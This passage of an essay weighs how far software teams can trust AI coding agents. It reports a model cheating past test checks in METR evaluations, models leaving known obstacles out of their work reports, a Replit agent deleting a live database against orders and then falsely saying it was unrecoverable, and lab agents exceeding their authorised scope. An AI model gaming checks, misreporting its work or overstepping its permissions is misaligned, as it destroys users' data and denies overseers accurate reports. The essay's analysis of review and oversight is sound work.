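Leaving out the suspect attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, so the 270-hour figure is not a reliable measure of Sol's ability.

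A team that looks only at whether the checks pass is in effect using the bottom row. As an illustration, suppose an agent attempts 100 routine tasks. It solves 80 properly, cheats its way past the checks on 5 and visibly fails 15, so about 6 percent of the 85 passing results are bad. On 100 harder tasks, it might solve 30, cheat on 30 and fail 40, so half of the passing results are bad even though the checks haven't changed. A pass can therefore be the weakest evidence on the tasks where the team most needs evidence.

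METR had people review suspicious runs before it finalized the scores. A software team can likewise review a sample of its agents' transcripts and keep some tests where the agents can't read or edit them. Clear instructions also help, since METR believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the task's wording. These precautions reduce cheating, but they don't show how much went undetected.

METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review. The result is also unflattering to OpenAI's model, so pressure from the company seems unlikely to explain it.

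A misleading summary can also get a bad change past a human reviewer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. If an agent couldn't run the shop's accounting job and omits this from the pull request, the reviewer may approve the rename without realising that nobody has tested the job. Reviewers should look at the record of which checks ran as well as the agent's account of them.

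### Failures in ordinary software work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not edit.

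These changes are sensible because they don't depend on the agent following instructions. Lemkin had written a ban, but the software still let the agent delete the data. Removing a permission is a much stronger limit than asking the agent not to use it. The false report about restoring the data also matters, because a less persistent user might have believed it and lost the records for good.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of the company's cloud services had a 13-hour interruption the previous December after Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

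The following month, the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing had linked a series of outages partly to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

Amazon's explanation of the December outage is plausible, but the case remains relevant to delegation. People still decide what an agent can access, and here they apparently gave it too much access. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting the whole environment. Peer review could have stopped the deletion before it affected customers, whether the person or the agent was at fault. A rule that covers only AI-assisted changes would miss the same mistake made by hand, so it seems better to base the rule on what a change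 could damage.

AI laboratories also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their permitted scope. After one such incident in July, OpenAI paused part of its training while it made its research environments more secure and expanded its monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These incidents happened in research and testing, often with unusual tasks and unreleased models, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent will misbehave during a refactor. They do show that a very capable agent can still exceed its permissions.

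### The case for trusting agents more

Supporters of more delegation can fairly object that people don't meet the standard being applied to agents. Developers also delete databases, misread requests and approve bad changes. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human solutions that their own projects had once merged, and most testers in Anthropic's study failed to refuse a dangerous command that an automatic classifier usually stopped. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged pull requests and found no more bugs in agents' work than in people's. If people and agents let through equally few serious defects, requiring human review for agents alone would take time without making customers safer.

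Another argument is that reliability is rising fast. Between March and October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) for OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents would reach 95 percent success in about 21 months and 99 percent in under three years. METR's trend is in the same direction, and its report on Anthropic also found signs of a larger role for fully autonomous work. A company's rules for today's agents could therefore soon be too strict.

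The incident reports also don't show how often accidents happen, because they don't count how much work agents do. The Next Web's weekly count of Claude Code's public commits works out to about 135 million a year. If a dozen serious accidents with that agent made the news in a year, that would be about one for every 11 million public commits. A person who deletes a database by mistake rarely makes the news, so public reports may make agents look worse than people.

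Supporters can add that an agent can be worth using even if it isn't safe to leave unchecked. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50 percent success rate can be transformative when a person reviews the output and keeps only the good results, but disastrous when the output goes straight to customers. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They apparently found the newest model very valuable even though agents still failed more than half of the longer tasks when left alone.

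This last argument is convincing, but it only supports delegation with review. The comparison with people is also sound in principle, and a team should make it on the same type of change, counting the defects that reach users. But the risks can differ even when the averages are equal, because an agent can repeat one misunderstanding across hundreds of files before anyone notices. The public evidence on bugs comes mostly from merged changes, which a person had often read or repaired first, so it can't show what would happen without that review.

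The growth in reliability is real, though the 21-month figure is a rough extrapolation from two points, and OpenAI says changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Success on long tasks can double while short tasks still fail too often, for instance because the requests are unclear. Greater ability also doesn't necessarily make an agent's results easier to trust, as shown by Sol's cheating and the omissions in the November models' reports.

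The missing denominator weakens the critics' case as much as the supporters say, but it also weakens the supporters' case. The estimate of one accident in 11 million commits includes only accidents that became news, and a person may have steered or checked most of those commits. Few of the organisations in LeadDev's survey track escaped defects, so most companies probably couldn't supply the missing numbers. Under the 3/n rule, a year with no known accidents is good evidence of safety only if the team knows how many changes it merged unchecked and would have noticed the bad ones.
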